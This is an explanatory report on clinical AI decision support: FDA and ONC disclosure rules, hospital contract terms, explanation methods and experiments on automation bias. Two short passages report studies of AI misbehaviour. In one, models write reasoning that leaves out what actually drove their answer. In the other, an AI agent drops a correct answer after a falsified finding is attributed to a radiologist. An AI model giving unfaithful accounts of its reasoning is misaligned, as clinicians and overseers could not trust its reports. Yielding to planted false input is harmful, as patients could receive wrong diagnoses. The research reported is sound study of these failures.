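Documentation is often incomplete even for tools that FDA has authorised as devices. FDA publishes a summary for most of them. *A Scoping Review of Reporting Gaps in FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of study participants, and 81.6% left out their ages. Fewer than half gave detailed results from performance studies.

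In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Nearly half of the summaries did not describe the study design, and about 95% lacked demographic information. The two audits cover largely the same devices, so they support each other's findings about the summaries but add little evidence about other products.

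A maker may have done tests that a thin public summary leaves out. FDA's reviewers see a longer, confidential file, and a buyer may be able to get more information from the maker. But a doctor who wants to know whether a device works in patients like hers usually cannot find out from the public record. For software outside device regulation, FDA publishes no such summary.

### The rise and fall of the source attributes

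For almost two years, a federal rule gave American hospitals part of this information by default. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme for electronic health records. Software companies don't have to seek certification, but providers need certified software to earn higher Medicare payments and avoid cuts, according to National Law Review. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software.

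ONC (2024) published the rule, known as HTI-1, on 9 January 2024. It required developers of certified software to disclose 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes these as standard categories of information on how the developer had built, validated and maintained the tool. They included the tool's known risks and inappropriate uses, according to Healthcare Dive. People soon called these disclosures a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that the definition of a predictive tool did not depend on its purpose or level of risk, so the rule covered far more than the software that FDA regulates. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft.

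Developers had to comply from 31 December 2024. On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to remove the requirement, along with developers' duty to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, effective 28 December. HTI-5 removed 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it did remove the source attributes, both for predictive tools and for tools based on clinical guidelines.

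The proposal in the Federal Register (2025) gives the government's reasons. Developers had told ONC that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The agency knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at a source attribute, or that disclosure had led a hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on its own patients. In 2024 it had predicted savings of up to $3 billion over ten years from hospitals choosing better sepsis models, but it now believed these savings were not occurring. Developers of certified software complained that the rule did not apply to other technology companies selling similar tools, and ONC agreed that it lacked the power to treat all developers alike. It also argued that removal would encourage innovation and comply with President Trump's order to review AI rules linked to his predecessor's policies.

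Hospitals and clinicians mostly wanted to keep the disclosures. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision support requirements unchanged (AHA, 2026). The National Rural Health Association (NRHA) pointed out that rural hospitals had already spent heavily to comply with HTI-1. According to Healthcare Innovation's *What Clinical Groups Told HHS They Need to Accelerate AI Adoption*, the Medical Group Management Association warned that practices could lose information about how developers built and validated their models, and might face more evaluation work and liability. The American Academy of Family Physicians objected to a separate proposal to drop the testing of certified software in real use (AAFP, 2026). ONC also adopted part of that proposal, and developers now have to report results only for certain data connections.

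California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputed each reason. His office had been asking hospitals since August 2022 how they dealt with bias in commercial algorithms. Many said they relied on the seller's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and that they could not see how it worked because the information was proprietary. He also cited a March 2025 CHAI survey, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important, and the use of CHAI's model cards in 36 health systems. He argued that ONC should have improved the federal cards if some clinicians found them hard to use, and that an executive order does not by itself justify repealing a rule.

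His evidence shows that hospitals want this information, but not that they used the source attributes. His inquiry began more than two years before the disclosures existed, and CHAI's members had chosen to join a group that promotes such cards. His strongest evidence is that the 36 health systems adopted a similar card without a federal requirement.

ONC's case is weaker. When it published its proposal, hospitals had been able to see the source attributes for about a year, which is little time to choose a product, test it and publish the results. Hospitals also have little reason to publish records of who opened a model card, so we can't infer much from the lack of public evidence about whether people read them. ONC is probably right that few doctors would read 31 items during an appointment, but that is a reason to give doctors a short statement and the purchasing committee the full list.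 FDA's advice on layered information already allows this. The complaint about unequal treatment is fair, but removing the duty from everyone would make treatment equal only by leaving hospitals with less information.

The duty could return in some form. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may revisit AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, which it could propose before the end of 2026. It is unclear whether HTI-6 would include new disclosure requirements.

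### What a buyer can still demand

Under HTI-5, developers can still provide source attributes and hospitals can still insist on them. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) advises providers to review their licence and service agreements, because many features that certification used to guarantee will now depend on contracts. Some commenters feared that developers would charge hospitals extra for these features. ONC replied that customers were probably paying for them already, and that separate prices would at least show what each one cost. It expects developers to spend their savings on innovation rather than lower prices, so a hospital has good reason to ask for the documentation at no extra charge.

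Anti-discrimination law gives hospitals another reason to ask. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their decision support tools use inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. HTI-5 doesn't change that duty, but it removes a convenient way to meet it. Hospitals in California should also check the status of SB 503, a bill introduced in 2025 that proposed requiring developers and users of clinical AI to look for and reduce biased effects on protected groups.

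A contract for the kidney tool could include these terms:

- The maker supplies a completed model card that covers everything on FDA's list, and guarantees that it is accurate. The guarantee matters because, as Bonta's letter notes, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement in 2024 with a healthcare AI company over false claims about its products.
- The card gives sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the hospital will use, with results and patient numbers for each important subgroup.
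- The maker lists every input, including any that measure a characteristic protected by Section 1557.
- Before the tool goes live, the hospital can run it on its own patients without showing the results to clinicians.
- The maker gives written notice of any change to the model, inputs or threshold, with new test results, and the hospital can postpone the update until it has checked them.
- The hospital can share its findings about the tool's accuracy and errors with regulators, researchers and other hospitals.
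- The hospital can leave the contract without penalty if performance falls below an agreed level.

If the maker says that FDA does not regulate the kidney tool, or has chosen not to enforce the rules against it, that claim depends on meeting the fourth criterion. A hospital can ask for the information the maker uses to meet it. If the maker cannot produce this information, the hospital has a reason to doubt the tool's legal status as well as its accuracy.

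A large hospital group can refuse to buy without these terms, but a rural hospital or small practice often has to accept the seller's standard contract. HTI-1 helped these small buyers most, because developers owed them the same disclosures as everyone else. Small buyers can recover some bargaining power by buying through a group or by asking for CHAI's standard card, which a developer can easily reuse for other customers once it has filled one in.

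## Showing the reasons for a recommendation

A doctor can learn from good documentation that about half of the kidney tool's flags are correct, but not whether the flag on her own patient is one of them. To judge that flag, she needs to know why the tool raised it. FDA's fourth criterion rests on the assumption that a professional who can review the basis for a recommendation will not have to rely on it blindly. Researchers have tested that assumption several times, with mixed results.

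Explanations also serve people other than the doctor. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024) write that explanations can help developers find faults in a model, help a person and an AI system decide together, and justify a decision to someone who may want to appeal it. One explanation may not do all of this, so they advise policymakers to specify its purpose. Most experiments on explanations in medicine concern the clinician's decision.

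### Kinds of explanation

The simplest explanation is a rule. Software compares the patient's data with the conditions in a guideline and shows which ones the patient meets, for example that an adult with diabetes has gone more than a year without a kidney test. If the software decides by that rule, the doctor can check every step, though she still has to judge whether the guideline suits a patient with several illnesses. However, a maker can attach a guideline to the output of a machine-learning model that never used it, and the doctor would see the same screen.

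Models that learn from medical records often come with feature weights, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score. A common method, SHAP, adds the inputs in every possible order, records how the prediction changes each time, and averages the changes. Suppose the kidney tool gives an average patient a 10% chance of disease. Adding only this patient's creatinine result raises the estimate to 30%, adding only her blood pressure raises it to 15%, and adding both raises it to 45%. Creatinine adds 20 percentage points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 25. Blood pressure adds 5 or 15 points, so its weight is 10. The weights sum to the 35-point difference between this patient and the average one, but they don't show that the two inputs together raise the estimate by more than the sum of their separate effects.

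Feature weights describe the model, but clinicians can easily mistake them for facts about the disease. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may read a correlation as a cause. Some inputs also reflect staff behavior. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes BEACON, a risk model in clinical use that relied partly on how recently clinicians had ordered laboratory tests. Its score could fall because the results were getting old, and a clinician might think the patient was improving. Clinicians could see this from the feature weights only if the display included the age of the results.

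When a model scores an image, software can produce a heat map by colouring the regions that most affected the score. One way to identify these regions is to calculate how much the score would change if each region changed slightly. The map doesn't show which feature in a region affected the score. A coloured patch at the base of a lung might reflect fluid, scarring or the edge of a medical device.

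A tool can also show earlier patients whose data resemble this patient's, along with their diagnoses. Doctors already reason from past cases, and if six of the ten closest matches had kidney disease, that gives a rough idea of the odds. The quality of the matches depends on the model, which may pair two patients because the same clinic entered their records. If the display leaves out matches without the disease, almost any warning that a patient has it will look well founded.

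Language models can cite sources using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a library of guidelines, textbooks or papers and passes the best matches to the model. The model writes an answer and lists the passages it used, so the doctor can read them. The danger is that a passage may cover the right disease and drug without establishing the answer.

A language model can also write out step-by-step reasoning (a "chain of thought"). A doctor can read it like a colleague's note and may spot a wrong fact or a missed finding. But fluent text is persuasive even when it is wrong. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an earlier study in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

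Many tools show a confidence figure, which is useful if the maker has calibrated it so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% estimate have the disease. Calibration can fail when the tool moves to a hospital where fewer patients have the disease. A language model's statement that it is "90% sure" may not be based on any measurement. Even a well-calibrated figure does not give the doctor reasons to check against the patient's record.

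A tool can withhold a prediction instead of showing it with low confidence. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment in which clinicians worked alone, with all of a model's predictions, or with some of them withheld. The researchers withheld every wrong prediction and some correct ones. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives. A hospital would choose what to withhold less accurately, because it doesn't know in advance which predictions are wrong. It would also have to teach its staff that a missing prediction doesn't mean the patient is healthy.

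### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be plausible to a clinician without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the model actually used to make its recommendation. The clinician usually can't tell from the screen whether an explanation is faithful.

Suppose the kidney tool relies mainly on how often doctors have ordered blood tests, since doctors tend to test patients they are worried about. A display that attributes the flag to creatinine would be plausible but unfaithful. A faithful display would name the number of tests, which might strike the doctor as odd and could alert them that the model has learned something other than kidney disease.

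When software follows a rule, that rule is a faithful explanation of its recommendation. Feature weights and heat maps only approximate a complex model, and *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) argues that most such methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is. A model's written reasoning may be a justification produced after the fact. Turpin and colleagues (2023), cited by Bokov and colleagues, found that a model's explanation can leave out the information that drove its answer. Citations have a similar weakness, because a cited passage may not have influenced the answer.

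Makers can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the inputs. If the explanation attributes most of a flag to creatinine, replacing the patient's result with a normal one should lower the score sharply. Makers can also test whether doctors pay attention to the explanation. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), the developers of an insulin-dosing tool assigned its feature weights to the wrong inputs in 10 cases without warning the physicians. Experts had first checked that none of the false explanations could fit a rare but real patient. Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, but a hospital could run the same test before it installs a tool.

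### Heat maps and biased models

A faithful explanation should be most valuable when a model relies on the wrong thing. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. They assessed two written cases without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps on the chest X-rays.

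One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of the model's heat maps. The colours fall outside the lungs and on the bones, where low density is a sign of age, which was a reasonable warning that the model was using the wrong features of the image.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference of about 2 points between the biased model's results with and without heat maps was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). Heat maps may therefore help a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would be well below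 the 11.3 points lost.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites the 9.1-point loss while arguing that explanations can make errors harder to detect. Jabbour and colleagues' results don't support that claim. Clinicians did slightly worse when they saw the biased predictions without heat maps, so the predictions caused the loss.

### Later trials

Written reasoning has looked more promising. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without a language model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage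 points more accurate than those without GPT-4, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Some of this gain may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the model's help made the most difference, and the reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for the model's correctness.

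The evidence that reasoning helps radiologists reject wrong advice is weaker. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when they saw the reasoning. When they saw a diagnosis with only a few words added, the figure was 25.0% or 30.6%, depending on whether those words were correct. With the list of five diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63.3% or 80.0% of the time. This goes against FDA's view in 2022 that a list carries less risk of automation bias than a single answer. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 was wrong on partly different cases in each format. The radiologists rated the formats as about equally helpful, so a hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would have missed the difference in how often they followed wrong advice.

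Other studies have found that explanations have small or inconsistent effects. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors are crucial components of AI accuracy in medical decision making* (2024) reports on 359 cases in which the AI was right and the physician initially disagreed. Of these, 170 ended in error when the physician saw only the AI's answer, and 160 did when the physician also saw an explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a scoping review, includes an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, but also studies in which reassuring explanations encouraged over-reliance.

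*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several studies, similar cases and explanations in terms of medical concepts were associated with better decisions as well as better ratings. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinion of the tool, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence methodologically fragile, so it justifies trying similar cases but not assuming they will work.

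### The 2026 dermatology study

Citations should be easier to check than heat maps, because doctors know how to read a guideline. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) reports how 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries used citations from an AI tool called CORA. The tool searched guidelines and a textbook, answered multiple-choice questions and cited the passages it had used. It ran on Llama-4 Scout, a language model that a clinic could install on its own computers.

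Each physician answered 16 questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its passages and rated whether each passage supported that answer. The physician could then keep or change the original answer. The researchers removed the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a famous title would not sway the ratings.

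Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. With the tool's help they corrected 110 wrong answers, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

An average like this can hide a growing number of errors of the more worrying kind, in which a doctor gives up a correct judgement. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures that count only the decisions in which either the physician or the tool was right at first:

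- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the physician adopted the tool's answer, out of those where the physician was wrong and the tool was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the physician kept the original answer, out of those where the physician was right and the tool was wrong.

Ideally both would be 100%. They were 64.3% and 64.6%, so the physicians were neither following the tool blindly nor ignoring it. The results changed when the researchers separated the decisions by whether the physician thought at least one citation supported the tool.

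| | A citation seemed to support the tool | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, physician wrong: physician adopted the tool's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Tool wrong, physician right: physician kept the original answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support the advice, physicians adopted correct advice more often, but they also resisted wrong advice much less often. In 15 of the 23 cases where a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, the physician gave up a correct one.

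The physicians' trust in the citations was reasonable. In the 144 disagreements in the left-hand column, the tool was right 121 times and the physician 23 times. Always following the tool in those cases would have produced a net gain of 98 correct answers, compared with 78 in the study (93 gained and 15 lost). But citations are meant to help physicians spot the cases where the tool is wrong, and the citations failed to do that. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians could not reliably distinguish a passage that proved the answer from one that was merely on the right topic. They suggest testing designs that mark this difference and warn the user when the search found little.

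The figures on wrong advice come from only 23 and 25 decisions, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide (17.2% to 52.6% and 79.2% to 100%). The comparison was also not randomised. Physicians judged the support themselves after seeing the tool's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. The study therefore shows that perceived support and deference are associated, but not that one causes the other.

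The study can't show how much of the rise in accuracy was due to the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them and no group simply had a second chance to think. The researchers also used only the 45.5% of their questions for which the search had found enough material, and doctors in a clinic will often ask questions for which it finds too little.

### Does validation matter more?

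These results fit the argument by Ghassemi and colleagues in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current explanation methods cannot show whether a particular prediction is right. A heat map doesn't show how the model used the coloured region, so the doctor has to guess, and people tend to guess something sensible. They wanted hospitals to rely instead on thorough validation, which tests the tool's performance on new patients and in different groups.

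Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. Supporters of the validation view often compare AI with drugs such as paracetamol and metformin, which doctors prescribe because evidence shows they work, even though doctors don't fully know how.

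Critics reply that trial results carry over to new settings better for drugs than for models. In one example from the review, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand meant it could not grade many images. Validation can also miss important cases. An earlier analysis of BEACON's approach found that the timing of tests made little difference, but it excluded periods when blood pressure or lactate readings were missing, which is when the problem appears. This failure is a reason not to rely only on validation before installation. However, the problem was found in logs of the model in use, so it is a better argument for monitoring than for explanations.

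The case for explanations is stronger when something is wrong with a single case, such as the misfiled blood result. The doctor can catch that mistake by knowing which data the model used and where they came from, without understanding how the model works. The experiments with heat maps, reasoning and citations mostly tested the harder task of judging whether a model's answer was sound, so they provide little evidence about this simpler use of explanations.

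An explanation can also help someone contest a decision. A patient who sees only a score has little basis for challenging it, but if she learns that the score relied on a diagnosis she never had, she can ask the hospital to correct the error.

The argument from consent is less convincing. Some writers doubt that patients can give informed consent to a recommendation that nobody can explain. Blackman and Veerapen compare such recommendations with idiopathic disease, which has no known cause, and with diagnoses that doctors reach by ruling out everything else. Patients consent to treatment in both situations. To do so, they need to understand the likely benefits and harms, which a doctor using an AI tool can describe only with evidence of how well the tool works. Blackman and Veerapen also complain that many people who argue for explanation treat an unexplained tool as if it made the decision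 alone. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all unexplained decision support.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations but concede that critics have valid concerns, so defenders and critics disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, observe that an explanation may persuade people while giving little evidence that the prediction is dependable. A hospital should therefore refuse a poorly validated tool, however persuasive its explanations are. If a tool is well validated, the hospital should ask which errors its explanations would help a doctor catch.

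### What the law gives the patient

FDA's fourth criterion concerns what the professional can review and does not entitle patients to an explanation. European law gives patients two limited rights to an explanation.

Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person ask the organisation using a high-risk system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to uses listed in Annex III, and only where other EU law does not already provide it. A patient could use this right after an emergency department relied on AI to decide whom to see first. The kidney tool's patients could not, because that tool is high-risk under Annex I, not Annex III. Patients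 may also have trouble relying on the right before 2 December 2027, when the duties for Annex III systems begin.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies regardless of a tool's risk class under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A contract, a specific law or the person's explicit consent can justify an exception. Decisions that use health data need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, together with suitable safeguards. People who consented can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. For such automated decisions, Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

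Article 22 normally doesn't apply when a doctor reviews a tool's output, but a doctor's signature alone may not be enough to avoid it. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. The case was about credit, but a court might reason in the same way about a hospital whose doctors almost always follow a tool's recommendations.

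In February 2025, the same court held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula is not enough. A plausible explanation that does not reflect what the system did would not meet that standard.

### An explanation for the kidney tool

The doctor has to decide whether this patient should have a confirmatory test. She has the medical record, a few minutes, and no need to understand the whole model. The best explanation for her is a short list of the inputs that counted most, with their values, dates and origins, and a confidence figure based on the hospital's own results. It might look like this, with invented figures:

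> Consider a confirmatory kidney test. At this hospital, about 6 in 10 patients with a similar score had kidney disease. The score is higher because creatinine was 1.6 mg/dL on 3 March 2026 (Northside Laboratory), up from 1.1 on 8 September 2025, and because the patient has had high blood pressure since 2016. It is lower because the patient has no diabetes on record. Urine albumin is missing.

If the patient has never had blood taken at Northside, the doctor has found the misfiled result. She can see from the dates whether the score rests on old data, and from the line about missing values what the tool could not take into account. The screen should also show the inputs that lowered the score, because a list of only the reasons in favour will make any flag look convincing. The doctor may know that one of those inputs is wrong, for instance because another clinic diagnosed diabetes last month.

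A link to the guideline on confirming kidney disease would be useful if the display makes clear that the guideline supports the choice of test and was not used to calculate the score. The display could also link to similar cases, provided they include patients who turned out to be healthy. The maker should leave out written reasoning. The kidney tool is not a language model, so a second system would have to write the text, describing a calculation it had not made.

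Before the tool goes live, the maker should show that changing a listed input moves the score by roughly the amount the display implies. The hospital should then put some wrong blood results into test records and count how many its doctors notice. If the doctors miss most of the errors, the hospital should redesign the display and not count the explanation as a safeguard until doctors notice more of them.

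## Arranging the clinician's review so that it catches errors

A good display can help a doctor notice a wrong recommendation, but she may still accept it. Her review is often the last check before the tool's error reaches the patient, so hospitals need to know how often it fails. Researchers have measured this by deliberately giving clinicians some wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

### Experiments with planted errors

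In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, though the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

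The higher figures come from images with correct suggestions, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. A tool that starts with a perfect run and then gets 30% of cases wrong is also unusual.

Knowing about AI's weaknesses does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a chatbot's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

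Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the faulty advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, but the faulty advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the affected cases was about twice as large. Physicians could choose whether to look at the advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises medical research.

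### Smaller effects in pathology

Two pathology studies from 2026 found much lower rates. Both counted the mistakes a working model made on its own, rather than planting errors.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that one kind of DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 AI-aided readings (7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In only 29 readings did an expert who had been wrong alone give a right answer after seeing a correct AI estimate, although the experts' estimates moved closer to the true percentage on average. The AI may not have caused all 38 changes, because such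 estimates vary a good deal and no group repeated the task without it.

In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test a tool that they developed themselves. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without it, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the tool and 91.7% with it. A pathologist who was right without the tool followed it to a wrong diagnosis in only 12 of the 5,264 AI-aided readings (0.2%).

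### Why the results differ

Most of the gap comes from the choice of denominator. Guo and colleagues' tool was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings, so pathologists rarely had the chance to repeat its mistakes. In 93 of those 120 readings, or 77.5%, their final diagnosis matched the tool's mistake. That is close to what Dratsch and colleagues found among inexperienced radiologists.

In 81 of those 93 errors, however, the pathologist was also wrong without the tool, so the tool did not cause most of them. There were at most 39 readings in which the tool was wrong and the pathologist was right when working alone. In 12 of those, or at least 31%, the pathologist switched to a wrong answer when using the tool.

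Experiments with planted errors may exaggerate how many new mistakes a tool will cause, because planted errors can fall on easy cases that an expert would otherwise get right. A model's own errors tend to fall on hard cases, which people also get wrong. But a hospital that relies on review to catch the tool's errors should look at how often reviewers are right when the tool is wrong. In Guo and colleagues' study, pathologists reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of the 120 readings in which the tool was wrong. Their review gave little protection against the tool's errors, and the tool was safe mainly because it was seldom wrong.

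Clinicians may also behave differently with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which physicians' notes looked much the same with or without the chatbot's help. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

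The experiments are more useful for choosing how to arrange the review than for predicting a hospital's own rates, which may differ with its staff and tool.

### Judging first, and having time to judge

Having doctors record their own judgement before they saw the tool's did not raise their scores in a trial with 70 US physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues report that physicians who answered first scored 82%, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who used conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher than those who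 answered first, by 8.9 points.

This doesn't settle whether clinicians should judge a case before seeing the AI's advice, because the researchers did not plant errors in that advice. Seeing advice early helps when it is mostly good. Judging first is meant to guard against bad advice, and the trial provides little evidence about how well it does so.

When physicians went first, the AI received their answers before giving its own, and its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to withhold the doctor's answer from the tool until the tool has produced its output.

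Recording the doctor's first judgement makes most sense when the decision is serious and the doctor is examining the patient anyway. It also shows which decisions the tool changed. It would not work for the kidney tool's first pass through thousands of records, since no doctor has yet formed a view of those patients.

Time pressure also affects the review, though the evidence is thin. Rosbach and colleagues put a 10-second countdown on half of the images. Right answers turned wrong in 19 of 280 readings both with and without the countdown. But with the countdown, those wrong answers were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, and the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. A countdown only crudely imitates a busy clinic, where the pressure comes from the number of patients waiting.

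*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that laboratories buy AI to relieve overworked specialists, but automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. If a hospital uses all the time a tool saves to handle more cases, it may have none left for checking the tool. The hospital should work out how many minutes a doctor will have for each case before it promises that a doctor will review every one.

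### Second readers

A second reader can catch what the first one missed, unless the same thing misleads them both. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made clinicians less accurate, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. A second doctor who sees that the tool suggested cancer and that a colleague agreed has two reasons to go along, so she should read the case before she sees either opinion.

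Choosing the most skilled people as reviewers is not enough. Roy and colleagues also cite a study by Povyakalo and colleagues of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The software raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best. This seems to conflict with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that experience protects people. But the two studies involved different tasks, and skill is not the same as years of experience, so a hospital should check how its own senior staff perform.

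Another AI system can act as the second reader. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians without these cues (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the cues together, so it doesn't show which helped.

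An AI reviewer can be misled as well. In Roy and colleagues' pilot, an AI agent answered a question about a medical image and then received a false finding. The strongest model gave up its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases when a sentence attributed the finding to a radiologist, but in only 1 of 13 when the finding came from an image-analysis tool. The sample is tiny, and the two conditions differed in how the finding was delivered as well as in its source. Still, a hospital that adds an AI reviewer would be wise to hide the first reader's conclusion from it too.

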